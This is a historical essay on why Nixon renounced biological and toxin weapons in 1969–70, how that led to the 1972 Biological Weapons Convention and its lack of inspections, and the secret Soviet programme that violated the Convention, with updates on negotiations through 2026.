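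Congress began to use its control of the budget to restrict the programme. Wright describes hearings in the spring of 1969 on how the Army moved, tested and disposed of chemical weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee then voted to remove the entire $16 million authorisation for offensive research on chemical and biological weapons. In August, members attached conditions to the defence procurement bill that restricted open-air tests of lethal agents and purchases of delivery systems, and required the Secretary of Defense to report on the programme's spending every six months.

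This pressure probably explains why the review took place. Congress was already holding hearings when Laird asked for the review, and he worried throughout about how the government would explain its policy to Congress and the public. But protest explains the timing of the review better than its result, because the public was mostly angry about chemicals.

Some critics thought the announcement was mostly publicity. Arthur Kanegis, a researcher for a Quaker project on the arms industry, wrote in the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1970) that it might have disarmed Nixon's critics more than the country. He noted that Nixon spoke amid outrage over the massacre at Song My (My Lai) and within a day of the publication of McCarthy's book against the weapons. The outrage cannot have caused the policy, because the story broke in mid-November and Laird's staff had already supported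 a purely defensive programme on 8 October. It may have made Nixon keener to announce good news quickly.

### Arms control, biology and the Pentagon

*The Ban on Biological Weapons* (Ramsden, 1971), an Army major's thesis for the Army's staff college, was one of the first attempts to rank the causes. Ramsden considered public pressure, arms control and the difficulty of using the weapons in war, and concluded that the last was the "final overriding factor". He had only unclassified evidence, and apart from the arms control agency, the departments he approached told him little, so he relied heavily on the White House's own explanations. Any administration would rather say that it had given up a poor weapon than that it had yielded to protesters. However, declassified papers partly support his conclusion, because they show that officials also privately doubted the weapons' usefulness.

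Ramsden found that arms control played a key role too. Senator Mike Mansfield and Representative Gerald Ford expected the announcement to help the strategic arms talks, which had opened eight days earlier. The talks gave Nixon a reason to appear willing to disarm, but not to choose biological weapons in particular. The Soviet government wanted to ban chemical weapons as well, so giving up both would have been a bigger gesture. The Joint Chiefs had even argued that a nuclear agreement might make biological weapons more valuable.

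Wright suggests two motives besides the weapons' low utility. One was scientists' concern about the military use of advances in biology. Her evidence is that Fred Iklé, the director of the arms control agency, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1974 that a ban would reduce the danger of such abuse. Iklé was arguing for a treaty five years after the decision, so his testimony is weak evidence of Nixon's thinking in 1969.

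The other motive, which Wright calls "possibly decisive", was the fear that cheap weapons of mass destruction would strengthen weaker countries. Han Swyter, a former Defense Department official, argued at a National Academy of Sciences symposium in October 1969 that the spread of chemical and biological weapons would reduce American power by eroding the advantage of the country's nuclear and conventional forces. Officials may well have known the argument from Swyter or Meselson. But neither of Nixon's briefing papers included it in the case against biological weapons, and nobody raised it at the Council meeting. It seems unlikely to have been decisive unless Kissinger put it to Nixon privately.

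There is better evidence that the programme lacked powerful defenders. According to a New York Times report quoted by Ramsden, Laird acknowledged that he had to overcome opposition from the military chiefs, and explained that things looked different from a purely military position, without "the political considerations". General Wheeler had given way at the Council meeting, and the chiefs did not publicly oppose the policy after the announcement. Their limited resistance was partly a consequence of the weapons' low utility, since officers fight hardest for weapons they expect to need. But Laird's role was independent of theirs, and a Secretary of Defense who agreed with the Joint Chiefs could have made even a weak case for the weapons much harder to reject.

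### Chemical weapons as a comparison

Protest is a poor explanation for why Nixon gave up biological weapons first, because chemical weapons provoked more of it. Chemicals had killed the sheep at Dugway and leaked on Okinawa, and American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam every day. Foreign governments objected to chemicals too. In November 1969 Sweden introduced a resolution at the United Nations declaring that the Geneva Protocol covered any chemical agent used in war for its toxic effects on people, animals or plants. Only the United States, Australia and Portugal voted against it.

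Yet Nixon kept the chemical arsenal. The same officials had examined both kinds of weapon in the same months, and they had found a use for retaliating with chemical weapons but not with biological ones.

Nixon also conceded more on the chemical weapons that the military valued less. He promised not to use incapacitating chemicals first, but the only one in the arsenal was BZ, which Wright describes as expensive and unreliable. Kanegis reported in the FAS newsletter that BZ cost $20 a pound and that disabling a battalion took 10 tons, which works out at $400,000 per battalion. Nixon made no concession on tear gas and herbicides, which commanders wanted to keep using.

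Kanegis and Wright both saw the renunciation as a political bargain. Kanegis complained that Nixon had given up the unreliable part of the biological arsenal to protect weapons that mattered more. Wright called the decision a compromise that partly satisfied the critics but kept the option of using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. Laird had a similar aim in wanting to separate chemical from biological weapons. This explanation depends on the assessments, because Nixon had to know which weapons were worth least to make a concession that gave up little.

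If the renunciation was meant to quiet the opposition to chemical weapons, it only partly succeeded. According to Ramsden, 35 of the 43 Republican senators signed a letter praising the decision, and critics such as McCarthy welcomed it. But McCarthy complained that Nixon should have included chemical weapons, and the North Vietnamese government called the announcement a fraud because it left out tear gas and defoliants.

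The comparison between chemical and biological weapons is good evidence that judgements about their usefulness affected which ones Nixon renounced. It is weaker evidence that the scientists' analysis was responsible, because chemical weapons also had more funding and more determined supporters. Meselson thought the case for chemical retaliation deserved "critical examination", and the Joint Chiefs' support may have protected it from the scepticism officials showed towards biological weapons.

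### Were toxins chemical or biological?

The renunciation of toxins is harder to explain by low military utility, because toxins lacked some of the faults of living microbes. The main American examples acted within hours, and toxins could not spread from person to person. If Nixon had followed military advice alone, he might have kept at least some of them.

Nixon had not mentioned toxins on 25 November, and in December 1969 the New York Times reported that government agencies disagreed about whether toxins counted as chemical or biological under the new policy. The Office of the Historian lists a top-secret paper that the Defense Department prepared in response.

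The Pentagon had recently changed its mind about whether toxins were biological weapons. In the Joint Chiefs' dictionary of August 1968, biological warfare included the use of "toxic biological products". But the United Nations experts classified toxins as chemicals in their report of July 1969, and a Pentagon official, Benjamin Harris, told Kanegis that "we certainly subscribe to it". Kanegis was suspicious because Ivan Bennett, the chairman of the PSAC panel, had led the team that wrote the relevant chapter of the UN report. Bennett told him that his staff had been in daily contact with the Pentagon during the final drafting, but stressed that he had taken part as a private scientist.

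The scientific case for defining toxins as chemicals was respectable, and DuBridge accepted the new definition too. But it would let the armed forces keep toxins after Nixon's announcement and leave them a reason to go on growing bacteria at Pine Bluff. Meselson (1970) argued in *What Policy for Toxins?*, which he sent to Kissinger in January, that the government should not base its policy on a definition. Many bacteria make people ill by producing toxins inside the body, so an attacker who released the toxin directly would still be using disease as a weapon.

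On 31 December Kissinger ordered a study of toxins, in *National Security Study Memorandum 85*, to cover their military utility and their effect on America's international position. Michael Guhin of his staff had already advised him that the size of the programme should depend on the toxins' "relative utility as chemical weapons" and on whether stockpiling them helped national security. Officials therefore began by asking how useful toxins were as weapons, as they had with microbes.

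### What toxins might have been good for

The Review Group discussed toxins on 29 January 1970, according to minutes that Mauroni reprints. Admiral Vannoy of the Joint Chiefs described them as something between chemical and biological weapons. A small amount of toxin could cover a larger area than the same amount of most chemicals, but toxins did not persist on the ground. Captain Birdt of the State Department gave their incubation period as one to six hours, far shorter than the days or weeks that had been considered a drawback of microbes as weapons.

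Vincent McRae of the Office of Science and Technology was less impressed. Botulinum was the only lethal toxin the country had, and he thought it was a poor weapon because troops could be immunised with a toxoid, a harmless form of the toxin, which raised the dose an attacker needed by a factor of 100,000. Shellfish poison was more promising, since nobody expected an effective toxoid against it. But chemists would probably have to synthesise it to get a significant quantity, and they didn't yet know how. Sunlight broke toxins down, and an ordinary mask protected well against them.

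Kissinger used the point about masks to argue that toxins would be a poor means of retaliation. The United States had promised not to use chemical weapons first, so it would use toxins only in reply, and an enemy who had started a toxin war would already have masks. McRae agreed, but thought a combination of toxins and nerve gas might be better than either alone. Nerve gas would force the enemy into heavy suits, and even a small leak in a mask would be more dangerous with a toxin in the air.

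Vannoy's best argument was that the government knew very little about toxins. Researchers had given them little attention while working on microbes, and he thought toxins "may prove to be the best thing we have". He did not want the President to rule out systems that nobody had properly studied.

Meselson accepted that researchers could probably develop much more poisonous toxins, but he doubted this would help. Nerve agents already acted quickly and, unlike toxins, could attack through the skin. A stronger poison would mainly reduce the weight of munitions the Army had to ship. He estimated that chemical operations in Europe would need tens of tons of nerve agent munitions a day, while American forces in Vietnam were using thousands of tons of ordinary munitions a day. If an army was shipping 5,000 tons a day, eliminating 50 of them would save 1 per cent.

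Toxins therefore looked more useful than microbes in principle, but not of much use in practice. Vannoy said the United States could not produce them in quantity, and the study put its stock of lethal toxin at only 15 pounds. Guhin had found that toxins were currently being produced only for research.

### Three options

The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group gave the President three choices.

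| Option | What it allowed | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Offensive and defensive research, production and stockpiling of any toxin | Closest to Vannoy's position |
| II | The same, but only for toxins that chemists could synthesise; defensive research alone for those that required bacteria | DuBridge, Laird and, at first, Kissinger |
| III | Defensive research only, including protection against technological surprise | The arms control agency, the State Department and Meselson |

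Option II was a technically sensible compromise. It would have ended the need for a military plant to grow bacteria but left open the possibility of a better chemical weapon. In *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser (DuBridge)*, DuBridge (1970) told Kissinger that Option II would answer most of the President's critics, because the government would clearly have no military reason to keep Pine Bluff's biological plant. He thought Option III would achieve little more and would restrict the Pentagon unnecessarily, and that banning synthetic toxins might make it unclear which other chemicals the policy allowed.

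Gerard Smith (1970), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*, recommended Option III. He did not find the military case for toxins persuasive, and he thought keeping them would do far too much political damage. He said a toxin programme would weaken the credibility of the November announcement, make it harder to win support for the British draft treaty, and complicate ratification of the Geneva Protocol. After these diplomatic arguments, he added in one sentence that it might also interest other countries in toxins. The argument about the spread of weapons, which had been missing from the President's briefing on microbes, therefore reached Kissinger from an agency head this time.

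Meselson put more emphasis on that danger. As far as he knew, no country had a working toxin weapon, and he argued that the United States had strong reason to keep it that way. Countries without nuclear weapons might be reluctant to rely on germs because of the uncertainty and disgrace, but toxins could give them another way to threaten whole populations. He also appealed to Nixon's concern for his reputation. He wrote that many senior scientists thought a toxin programme would contradict the President's policy, and he quoted a Washington Post editorial saying that Nixon could hardly have "renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism".

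Nixon chose Option III, and the White House announced it on 14 February 1970. The New York Times report that FAS reprinted described the order as closing a loophole. A White House official called the original omission "a slip-up". According to the newspaper, the Pentagon had wanted to keep toxins, while diplomats feared that continued production would weaken the practical and propaganda effects of the November decision.

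Nixon's published explanation, as Ramsden quotes it, was that making toxins in quantity would require plants similar to those for biological agents, so it would be difficult to know whether a plant was producing only toxins. This was a good reason to give up toxins grown from bacteria, but Option II would have given those up too. Nixon's explanation did not cover why he also gave up toxins that chemists might one day make without bacteria.

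Smith's and Meselson's concern about credibility explains the extra step better. The Review Group had asked officials to draft a public justification for each option before the President chose. Renouncing botulinum made by bacteria while reserving the right to synthesise it would have been hard to explain to the scientists and foreign governments who had praised Nixon in November. It would also have offended people who objected to disease as a weapon, however the weapon was made. Moral revulsion therefore probably mattered more in this decision than in the first, at least as a political fact Nixon had to consider.

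The toxin decision thus counts against the view that Nixon simply followed expert judgements of military utility. His science adviser and his Secretary of Defense both recommended keeping the option of synthetic toxin weapons, but he gave it up. However, nobody had yet developed such a weapon, and existing toxins had little value, so he could protect his reputation without giving up much. The outcome might have been different if the Army had already had a synthetic toxin that its generals preferred to nerve gas.

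### Why nothing changed under Johnson

If low military utility had been enough to end the programme, it might have ended several years earlier. Senior officers had shown little interest in biological weapons by the mid-1960s. Mauroni points out that the Joint Chiefs' long paper on military strategy for fiscal years 1968 to 1975 gave Soviet chemical warfare one paragraph and did not discuss Soviet biological weapons.

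Officials had been trying to write a national policy on chemical and biological weapons since November 1963. In April 1966 Finn Larsen, a senior official in the Pentagon's research directorate, wrote that the effort had "essentially evaporated". He wanted to start again and settle the Pentagon's position first, because without one the services were planning with "ambiguity and indecision". Disagreements within the Pentagon were holding up a national policy. The next month, the Joint Chiefs set aside the arms control agency's draft on the grounds that there was no such policy.

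The most promising attempt came in early 1967, when Johnson's staff followed the scientists' advice and drafted a public promise not to use biological weapons first. They dropped it after the Joint Chiefs objected, as did McNamara in May.

The scientists asked for a promise not to strike first, which was much less than Nixon later gave, but Johnson did not make even that promise. It would have left the laboratories, the production plant and the stockpile in place, and for lethal agents it would only have made public what the government already intended.

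As Secretary of Defense, McNamara had sided with the Joint Chiefs in 1967, but Laird, who held the post in 1969, asked for the review himself and argued against them. Public pressure had also grown. The sheep deaths, the Okinawa leak and the votes in Congress all came after Johnson's staff had dropped the statement. Nixon may also have found it easier than Johnson to change the policy, since he could blame earlier administrations for neglecting it.

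The advice also changed. In 1967 the scientists proposed a limit on use, and no agency had completed a full study of whether the country needed the weapons. In 1969 PSAC recommended complete renunciation, and the government carried out what Nixon called its first thorough review in over 15 years. Because both the politics and the expert evidence had changed, the failure under Johnson doesn't clearly show which mattered more. It does show that scientists' advice and military indifference alone were not enough to produce even a modest promise.

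### Low utility and political pressure

The most convincing explanation is that political pressure prompted the renunciation, which was possible because biological weapons had low military utility. If officials had judged them as useful as chemical weapons, Nixon would probably have kept the stockpile and promised not to use it first, as he did with chemical weapons. That policy would have made a concession to his critics without depriving the Joint Chiefs of a weapon they wanted. Without the protest, biological weapons would probably have remained what Kissinger said they were in October 1969, a low priority that few senior officials thought about. The programme was cheap enough that it could have continued for a long time without their attention.

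Jonathan Tucker's later work is compatible with an explanation that combines several causes. In *A Farewell to Germs*, Tucker (2002) studied the decisions on microbes and toxins together and wrote of the "factors that shaped those decisions". He believed that the weapons worked, but this fits the explanation too, because a nuclear-armed country might have little need even for effective biological weapons.

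The scientists' contribution to the low valuation is harder to judge. Analysts in Laird's own department had reached a similar conclusion, and DuBridge was hesitant at the Council meeting. The PSAC report gave officials a detailed argument and a specific recommendation, which Kissinger largely adopted. Laird might have favoured defensive research even without the report, but he would have had a weaker answer to officers who said that only civilians with no knowledge of the weapons wanted to abolish them.

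The scientists also helped create the political pressure through their petition and Meselson's testimony, and critics in Congress used their arguments. Nixon's remark at the Council meeting about relaxing the scientists suggests he saw them partly as a constituency. He therefore heard their judgement that biological weapons were of little use both as military advice and as part of the public criticism he wanted to quiet.

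## How did the renunciation lead to the 1972 Convention, and why does the treaty lack inspections?

In August 1968, more than a year before Nixon renounced biological weapons, British delegates at the Geneva disarmament talks circulated a working paper proposing a separate treaty to ban them first and leave chemical weapons for later. Armies had used gas on a large scale in the First World War, and some governments thought they might need it again, if only to retaliate against an enemy who used it. Few governments thought they might need biological weapons, which the public also found more repugnant. American officials reached a similar conclusion a year later, that governments most readily give up weapons they do not expect to need.

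Britain, the treaty's first sponsor, had given up on inspections before Nixon took office. It said openly that it did not think anyone could verify a ban on either class of weapon, in the usual diplomatic sense of the word. Doctors and vets needed many of the same organisms, and a state could grow them quickly and cheaply in an ordinary laboratory.

Fred Mulley, a British Foreign Office minister, presented a draft treaty on 10 July 1969. *A Chronology of Events Relating to Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie, 2007) reprints the text. Parties would promise never to use, make or acquire biological weapons, or to do research aimed at making them. Instead of inspections, the British proposed investigations after a suspected attack. A country that believed it had suffered a biological attack could complain to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate and report to the Security Council.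 A country that suspected another of secretly making the weapons would have to complain directly to the Security Council.

The American delegation was lukewarm at first. A week before Mulley spoke, Ambassador James Leonard told the Geneva talks that his government was "not clear in our own minds" about a treaty on biological weapons alone. Nixon's message to the talks that day did not mention the British idea. Officials had also accidentally dropped from it a sentence Nixon had approved about the horror that chemical and bacteriological warfare aroused. They circulated a corrected text on 31 July. In August the Christian Science Monitor reported speculation in Washington that the omission reflected growing American ambivalence.

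### The Soviet change of position

The Soviet government and most other members of the talks wanted one treaty for both chemical and biological weapons. They argued that a ban on biological weapons alone might weaken the Geneva Protocol, which covered both, and make chemical weapons seem more acceptable. The demand also suited Soviet diplomacy, because American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Mulley's draft promised further negotiations on chemical weapons, but this did not satisfy the critics.

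Nixon's decision made the United States the most powerful supporter of the British draft. It also made a combined treaty less likely, because the United States was keeping its chemical arsenal for retaliation. Other governments could now accept a biological treaty that included the United States, or hold out for a combined one that it would not sign. After Nixon renounced toxins in February 1970, Britain added them to its draft.

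For 16 months after Nixon's announcement, the Soviet Union held out for a combined ban on chemical and biological weapons. On 30 March 1971 it and its allies introduced their own draft, which covered only biological weapons and toxins. Soviet diplomats said they still preferred a combined ban and blamed Western governments for blocking it. In August the American and Soviet delegations submitted identical texts, and states began signing the Convention on 10 April 1972. The US Senate did not consent to ratification until December 1974, after a long dispute over whether the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides. The Convention came into force on 26 March 1975.

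The National Academies' *Biological Threats and Terrorism* (2002), a workshop summary, credits Nixon with having "set in motion" the main diplomatic and legal steps against biological warfare. That is too generous, since Britain had already made its proposal. But a treaty that the United States opposed would have had little chance, and American support was in doubt before November 1969. It is harder to say how much the renunciation influenced the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders also wanted better relations with Washington, and the treaty constrained them little because they secretly violated it.

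### What the parties promised

In Article I, parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins that lack a peaceful justification, or weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. Under the other main articles, they must destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use, give no help to anyone seeking the weapons, and pass whatever measures they need to enforce the ban at home. They also agree to continue negotiating on chemical weapons and to exchange equipment and knowledge for peaceful biology.

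Article I judges biological agents by their purpose, a test lawyers call the general purpose criterion, and has no list of forbidden microbes or fixed limit on quantity. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but the same culture becomes illegal if the owner means to put it in a bomb, or keeps far more than vaccine work could need. According to INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025), this breadth has helped the treaty survive scientific progress. A microbe unknown in 1972 is covered as fully as anthrax. The wording also covers toxins however they are made, so it forbids the synthetic toxin weapons that DuBridge had wanted to keep possible.

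The same test makes violations hard to prove. If an inspector finds a fermenter full of anthrax bacteria at a vaccine plant, the species alone doesn't prove a violation, because a vaccine maker may need it too. The inspector has to judge whether the quantity makes sense for the plant's stated work, and a government that planned to cheat would have prepared records to justify that quantity.

The table compares Mulley's draft with the treaty that states signed.

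| Subject | British draft, July 1969 | Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Use in war | Explicit ban | No separate ban; the Geneva Protocol already had one |
| Research aimed at production | Ban | No mention |
| Toxins | No mention | Ban, whatever their origin |
| Destruction of stocks | Within three months | Within nine months |
| Complaint about an attack | To the Secretary-General, for investigation | To the Security Council |
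| Complaint about secret production | To the Security Council | To the Security Council |
| Routine inspections | None | None |

The British draft's ban on research conflicted with Decision Memorandum 35, which allowed offensive research for defensive purposes. Dropping the ban happened to remove this conflict. The final treaty bans development but not research, so American laboratories had more freedom in what they could study.

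The change to the complaint procedure mattered more. Mulley had submitted a companion resolution for the Security Council that would have let the Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks without a new vote each time. Under Article VI of the Convention, complaints go to the Security Council, and parties promise to cooperate with any investigation it starts. Any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, so the Soviet Union could have blocked one into its own conduct. A state complaining about the Soviet Union would also have had to provide evidence, which it could hardly collect without access to Soviet laboratories.

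No state used Article VI until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. In the Security Council, Russia and China voted for an investigation; the United States, Britain and France voted against it; and the other ten members abstained. Western governments regarded the accusation as disinformation. The episode does not show how the Council would treat a well-founded complaint, but a guilty permanent member could still block an investigation.

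### Did low utility weaken the treaty?

Iklé's argument for ratification in *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* is the best evidence that the United States accepted a treaty without inspections because it saw little military value in biological weapons. He conceded that compliance, particularly with the ban on development, was difficult to verify in relatively closed societies. His first reason for joining anyway was that the weapons' military utility was "dubious at best". The treaty did not deny the United States a viable military option, he said, and "verifiability is therefore less important".

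The earlier proliferation arithmetic helps explain why a treaty without inspections made sense to Washington. As before, let the loss from a hostile state's acquiring the weapons be 10 units. Suppose that a treaty without inspections lowers the chance of that by 5 percentage points and a treaty with inspections lowers it by 20. The first is then worth 0.5 units and the second 2. A country that valued its own biological weapons at 1 unit would insist on inspections, while one that valued them at 0.2 would accept either treaty. The United States had already given up its weapons, so it would gain from even the weaker treaty without giving up anything more.

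Iklé's reasoning nevertheless had a gap. A government loses little by giving up a weapon of little use to it, but it may still need verification to protect itself against another country's cheating. Cheating poses little danger only if the weapon is also of little use to the cheat, or if other weapons deter the cheat from using it. American officials thought their nuclear arsenal provided that deterrence, but they had much less reason to assume that Soviet planners shared their low opinion of biological weapons.

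The judgment that biological weapons had little military utility may also have lowered the standard of proof for compliance. American officials in the 1970s asked for "adequate" verification, which broadly meant the ability to detect militarily significant cheating in time to respond. Chevrier (2016), in *Verifying the Unverifiable*, argues that the Convention met this definition, although it is widely considered difficult to verify. A treaty without inspectors can meet it if officials believe that no amount of cheating could change the military balance.

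### Were inspections attainable?

The Soviet government had resisted foreign inspectors for years. The test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear explosions largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections. In the strategic arms agreements of 1972, both sides relied on satellites and other methods of verification that did not require entering each other's territory. Analysts could use satellite images to count missile silos, but not to distinguish a vaccine plant from a biological weapons plant.

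On the same invented figures, holding out for inspections would have been the better choice only if the chance of Soviet acceptance was at least 25 per cent, assuming that a refusal meant no treaty at all. The chance was probably much lower. The United States also had little to offer in exchange. It had already renounced the weapons unconditionally, and even if it had kept them to bargain with, the stockpile was so small that General Wheeler had counted it in pounds. A Soviet government that intended to cheat would have been very unlikely to open its laboratories in return for the destruction of so few weapons.

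Another explanation is purely technical. The National Academies summary attributes the lack of robust verification mainly to "reasons intrinsic to the technology", which was also the British view in 1968. Governments had always taken chemical weapons more seriously than biological ones, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an international inspectorate. This fits the idea that states demand inspections for weapons they value. But an army needs many tons of a chemical agent, which makes production easier to find, and by the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev's government had accepted foreign inspectors. Either difference might explain why only the chemical treaty has inspections, without reference to military utility.

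The weapons' low utility explains why the United States did not fight for inspections, but such a fight would probably have failed anyway because of Soviet resistance and the nature of biology. More modest terms had a better chance. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange annual reports on such matters as their high-security laboratories, and in 1987 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports of chemical or biological attacks, much as Mulley had proposed. Neither measure would have exposed a well-hidden factory, but both could have given governments grounds to ask questions earlier.

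### The protocol rejected in 2001

In the 1990s the parties began negotiating a legally binding protocol to supplement the treaty with declarations and visits. The Clinton administration supported the idea cautiously. Susan Koch, a senior Pentagon official, explained why in testimony published by International Information Programs, a US government information service. She said a state could quickly make enough of an agent to matter militarily, so the usual tools of arms control would be of limited use. She thought a protocol could still serve "the more limited goal of strengthening confidence" by making countries' biological work more transparent.

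Koch rated the weapons more highly than Iklé did, but she expected no more from inspections. Biological weapons were dangerous even in small quantities, which were easy to hide. Her testimony therefore supports the technical explanation for the treaty's lack of inspections, since even officials who took the weapons seriously doubted that anyone could verify the ban.

President George W. Bush's government refused to support the draft in 2001, and the talks stopped. It believed that visiting officials would miss cheats and might learn the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. In 1974 the American government had accepted a treaty it could not verify because it expected to lose little. By 2001 it already belonged to the treaty, and verification would have placed new burdens on its own laboratories and a large biotechnology industry.

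### A working group and an AI proposal

The deadlock lasted until 2022, when the parties' five-yearly review conference set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, later wrote that "no issue would be off the table", including verification and legally binding measures (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2024). The group works by consensus, so any member of the treaty can block a result. The treaty now has 190 members, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*.

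On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel thought the political signal was worth exploiting after two decades of American reluctance, but wrote that some specialists increasingly doubt that true verification is possible, and that none of them expects AI alone to provide it.

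Trump gave the subject less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the White House published no plan, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a critical account on the disarmament blog The Trench. American officials gave more detail in Geneva that December, at a lunchtime event outside the formal meeting. Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary of State for arms control, suggested using AI to help governments complete their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification again only in his last paragraph, without connecting it to AI.

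Some of these uses are plausible. Software could compare a country's declared laboratories with its scientific papers and equipment purchases, and point analysts to mismatches. But it could use only data that governments supplied or left in the open, and the Convention gives no one a right to enter a laboratory and collect more. If the software found an unexplained purchase of fermenters, analysts would face the old problem of working out what the owner intended to do with them. AI might help choose where to send inspectors, but the parties would still have to agree to admit them.

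### The negotiations in 2026

The working group had hoped to finish in December 2025 but could not agree on a final report. The parties' annual meeting the following week lasted only one day because Russia blocked the agenda. The group made modest progress at another session in February 2026. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that when the group met again in August, the American delegation questioned the term "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections at other recent sessions.

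By the end of that week, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the report's text. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) describes how a Dutch facilitator settled almost all the remaining points about verification by borrowing language from Article I. But these agreements are provisional and lapse if the group cannot adopt the whole report. Bencini warned the delegates that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some individual delegates had already begun to wonder whether a different forum might be better. Richard Guthrie, who wrote the CBW Events account, thought the Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice.

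The group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, so its outcome is unknown as of October. The next review conference, in 2027, would then have to act on the group's report, and the one after that is not until 2032. Even full agreement in December would not create an inspectorate. The draft discussed in late 2025 proposed another working group, open to all parties, to develop verification measures that might eventually become legally binding.

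## Did other states share the American judgment, and does it still hold?

The Soviet Union violated the Convention from the day it came into force. Its leaders had approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme after their diplomats agreed the treaty's text with the Americans and a few months before the Soviet Union signed it. Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* dates the approval to the end of 1971. Leitenberg had helped Meselson organise the scientists' petition in 1966, and later co-wrote the main history of the Soviet programme, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), with Zilinskas and Kuhn.

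Russia still keeps the archives on the Soviet biological weapons programme closed. For their history of the programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen scientists who had worked in it. But *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that even senior managers on the civilian side lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made decisions. Historians therefore know much more about what the Soviet Union built than about why it did so.

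### The programme after the treaty

The Soviet Union began work on biological weapons in 1928. From the early 1970s, its scientists tried to use genetic engineering, then a new Western technique, to make microbes better suited to war than natural ones. Many of them worked for Biopreparat, which posed as part of the civilian drug industry but reported to the military.

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 Soviet research, development and production sites, as well as a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were kept on standby for a major war with the United States. If the government expected one, they could together have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year, whereas General Wheeler had described the American stockpile in pounds.

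The Soviet military's means of delivery were much less impressive. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, claimed in his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), that the Soviet Union had prepared intercontinental missiles to carry biological agents. Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for such missiles. He could confirm only sprayers for medium bombers and small bombs dropped from aircraft, and neither could reach any part of the United States except Alaska. Alibek's memoir is valuable testimony about the institutes he helped run, but he was less well placed to know what the missile forces had.

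The programme also harmed Soviet citizens. In the early 1970s smallpox virus from an open-air test infected a scientist on a research ship, who carried the disease to the port of Aralsk, where several people died. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and the wind carried them across part of the city and six villages. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that Meselson considered plausible during the 1980s. But a team he led to the city in 1992 found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day. The accident confirmed that an invisible cloud could kill people miles away, as the American field trials had implied.

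### Exposure and denial

Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, senior American and British officials pressed the Soviet leadership as many as 15 times to end it. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo papers prove he knew about it. Since November 1986, his colleagues had discussed destroying the stockpile while keeping the rest of the programme.

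Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the Convention. He promised to close it, and in September his government agreed to let American and British visitors into the military laboratories. Russian negotiators then stalled, and the talks on access gradually ended in 1996. After Vladimir Putin came to power, the government withdrew the admission and said that all Soviet work had been defensive. Three Defence Ministry institutes have stayed closed to outsiders.

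### Did the Soviet leaders think Nixon was lying?

Many people in the Soviet programme apparently believed that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. Zilinskas writes that the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed all had to attend briefings where KGB officers told them this. Some found these talks a crude appeal to patriotism. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a trick, and that he changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the old American sites and saw no sign of a weapons programme.

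The Americans had tried to show that their decision was real. In August 1972 Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet health minister, visited Fort Detrick, where the government was converting weapons laboratories to cancer research. He complained that the visit had been superficial. Soviet officials later claimed that the weapons work had moved to a university or a private company, which no brief tour could have disproved.

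The people at the top are less likely to have been deceived. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the Soviet intelligence services had enough raw information to know that the American programme had ended. Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence never identified a place where a secret American programme could have operated. However, military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities to help generals win money for their projects, and a sceptic in the leadership would have found it very hard to disprove the claim of a hidden American programme.

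American agencies made the claim more believable. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. Leitenberg says that the National Security Council and the CIA first heard of this in early 1971, and that the operation stopped by mid-year. The operation therefore undermined the President's policy for more than a year, while Soviet officials were deciding what to do about their own programme.

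Nobody has established how much the deception affected the Soviet programme. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as saying that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work. They also call it a horrendous mistake that may have reinforced an existing belief, according to the review of their book in Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Leitenberg found no reference to the deception in the Central Committee papers he obtained, but these date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. Zilinskas did not include it among the six factors he listed in 2016 to explain the expansion. The deception probably helped the programme's supporters win an argument they were already making.

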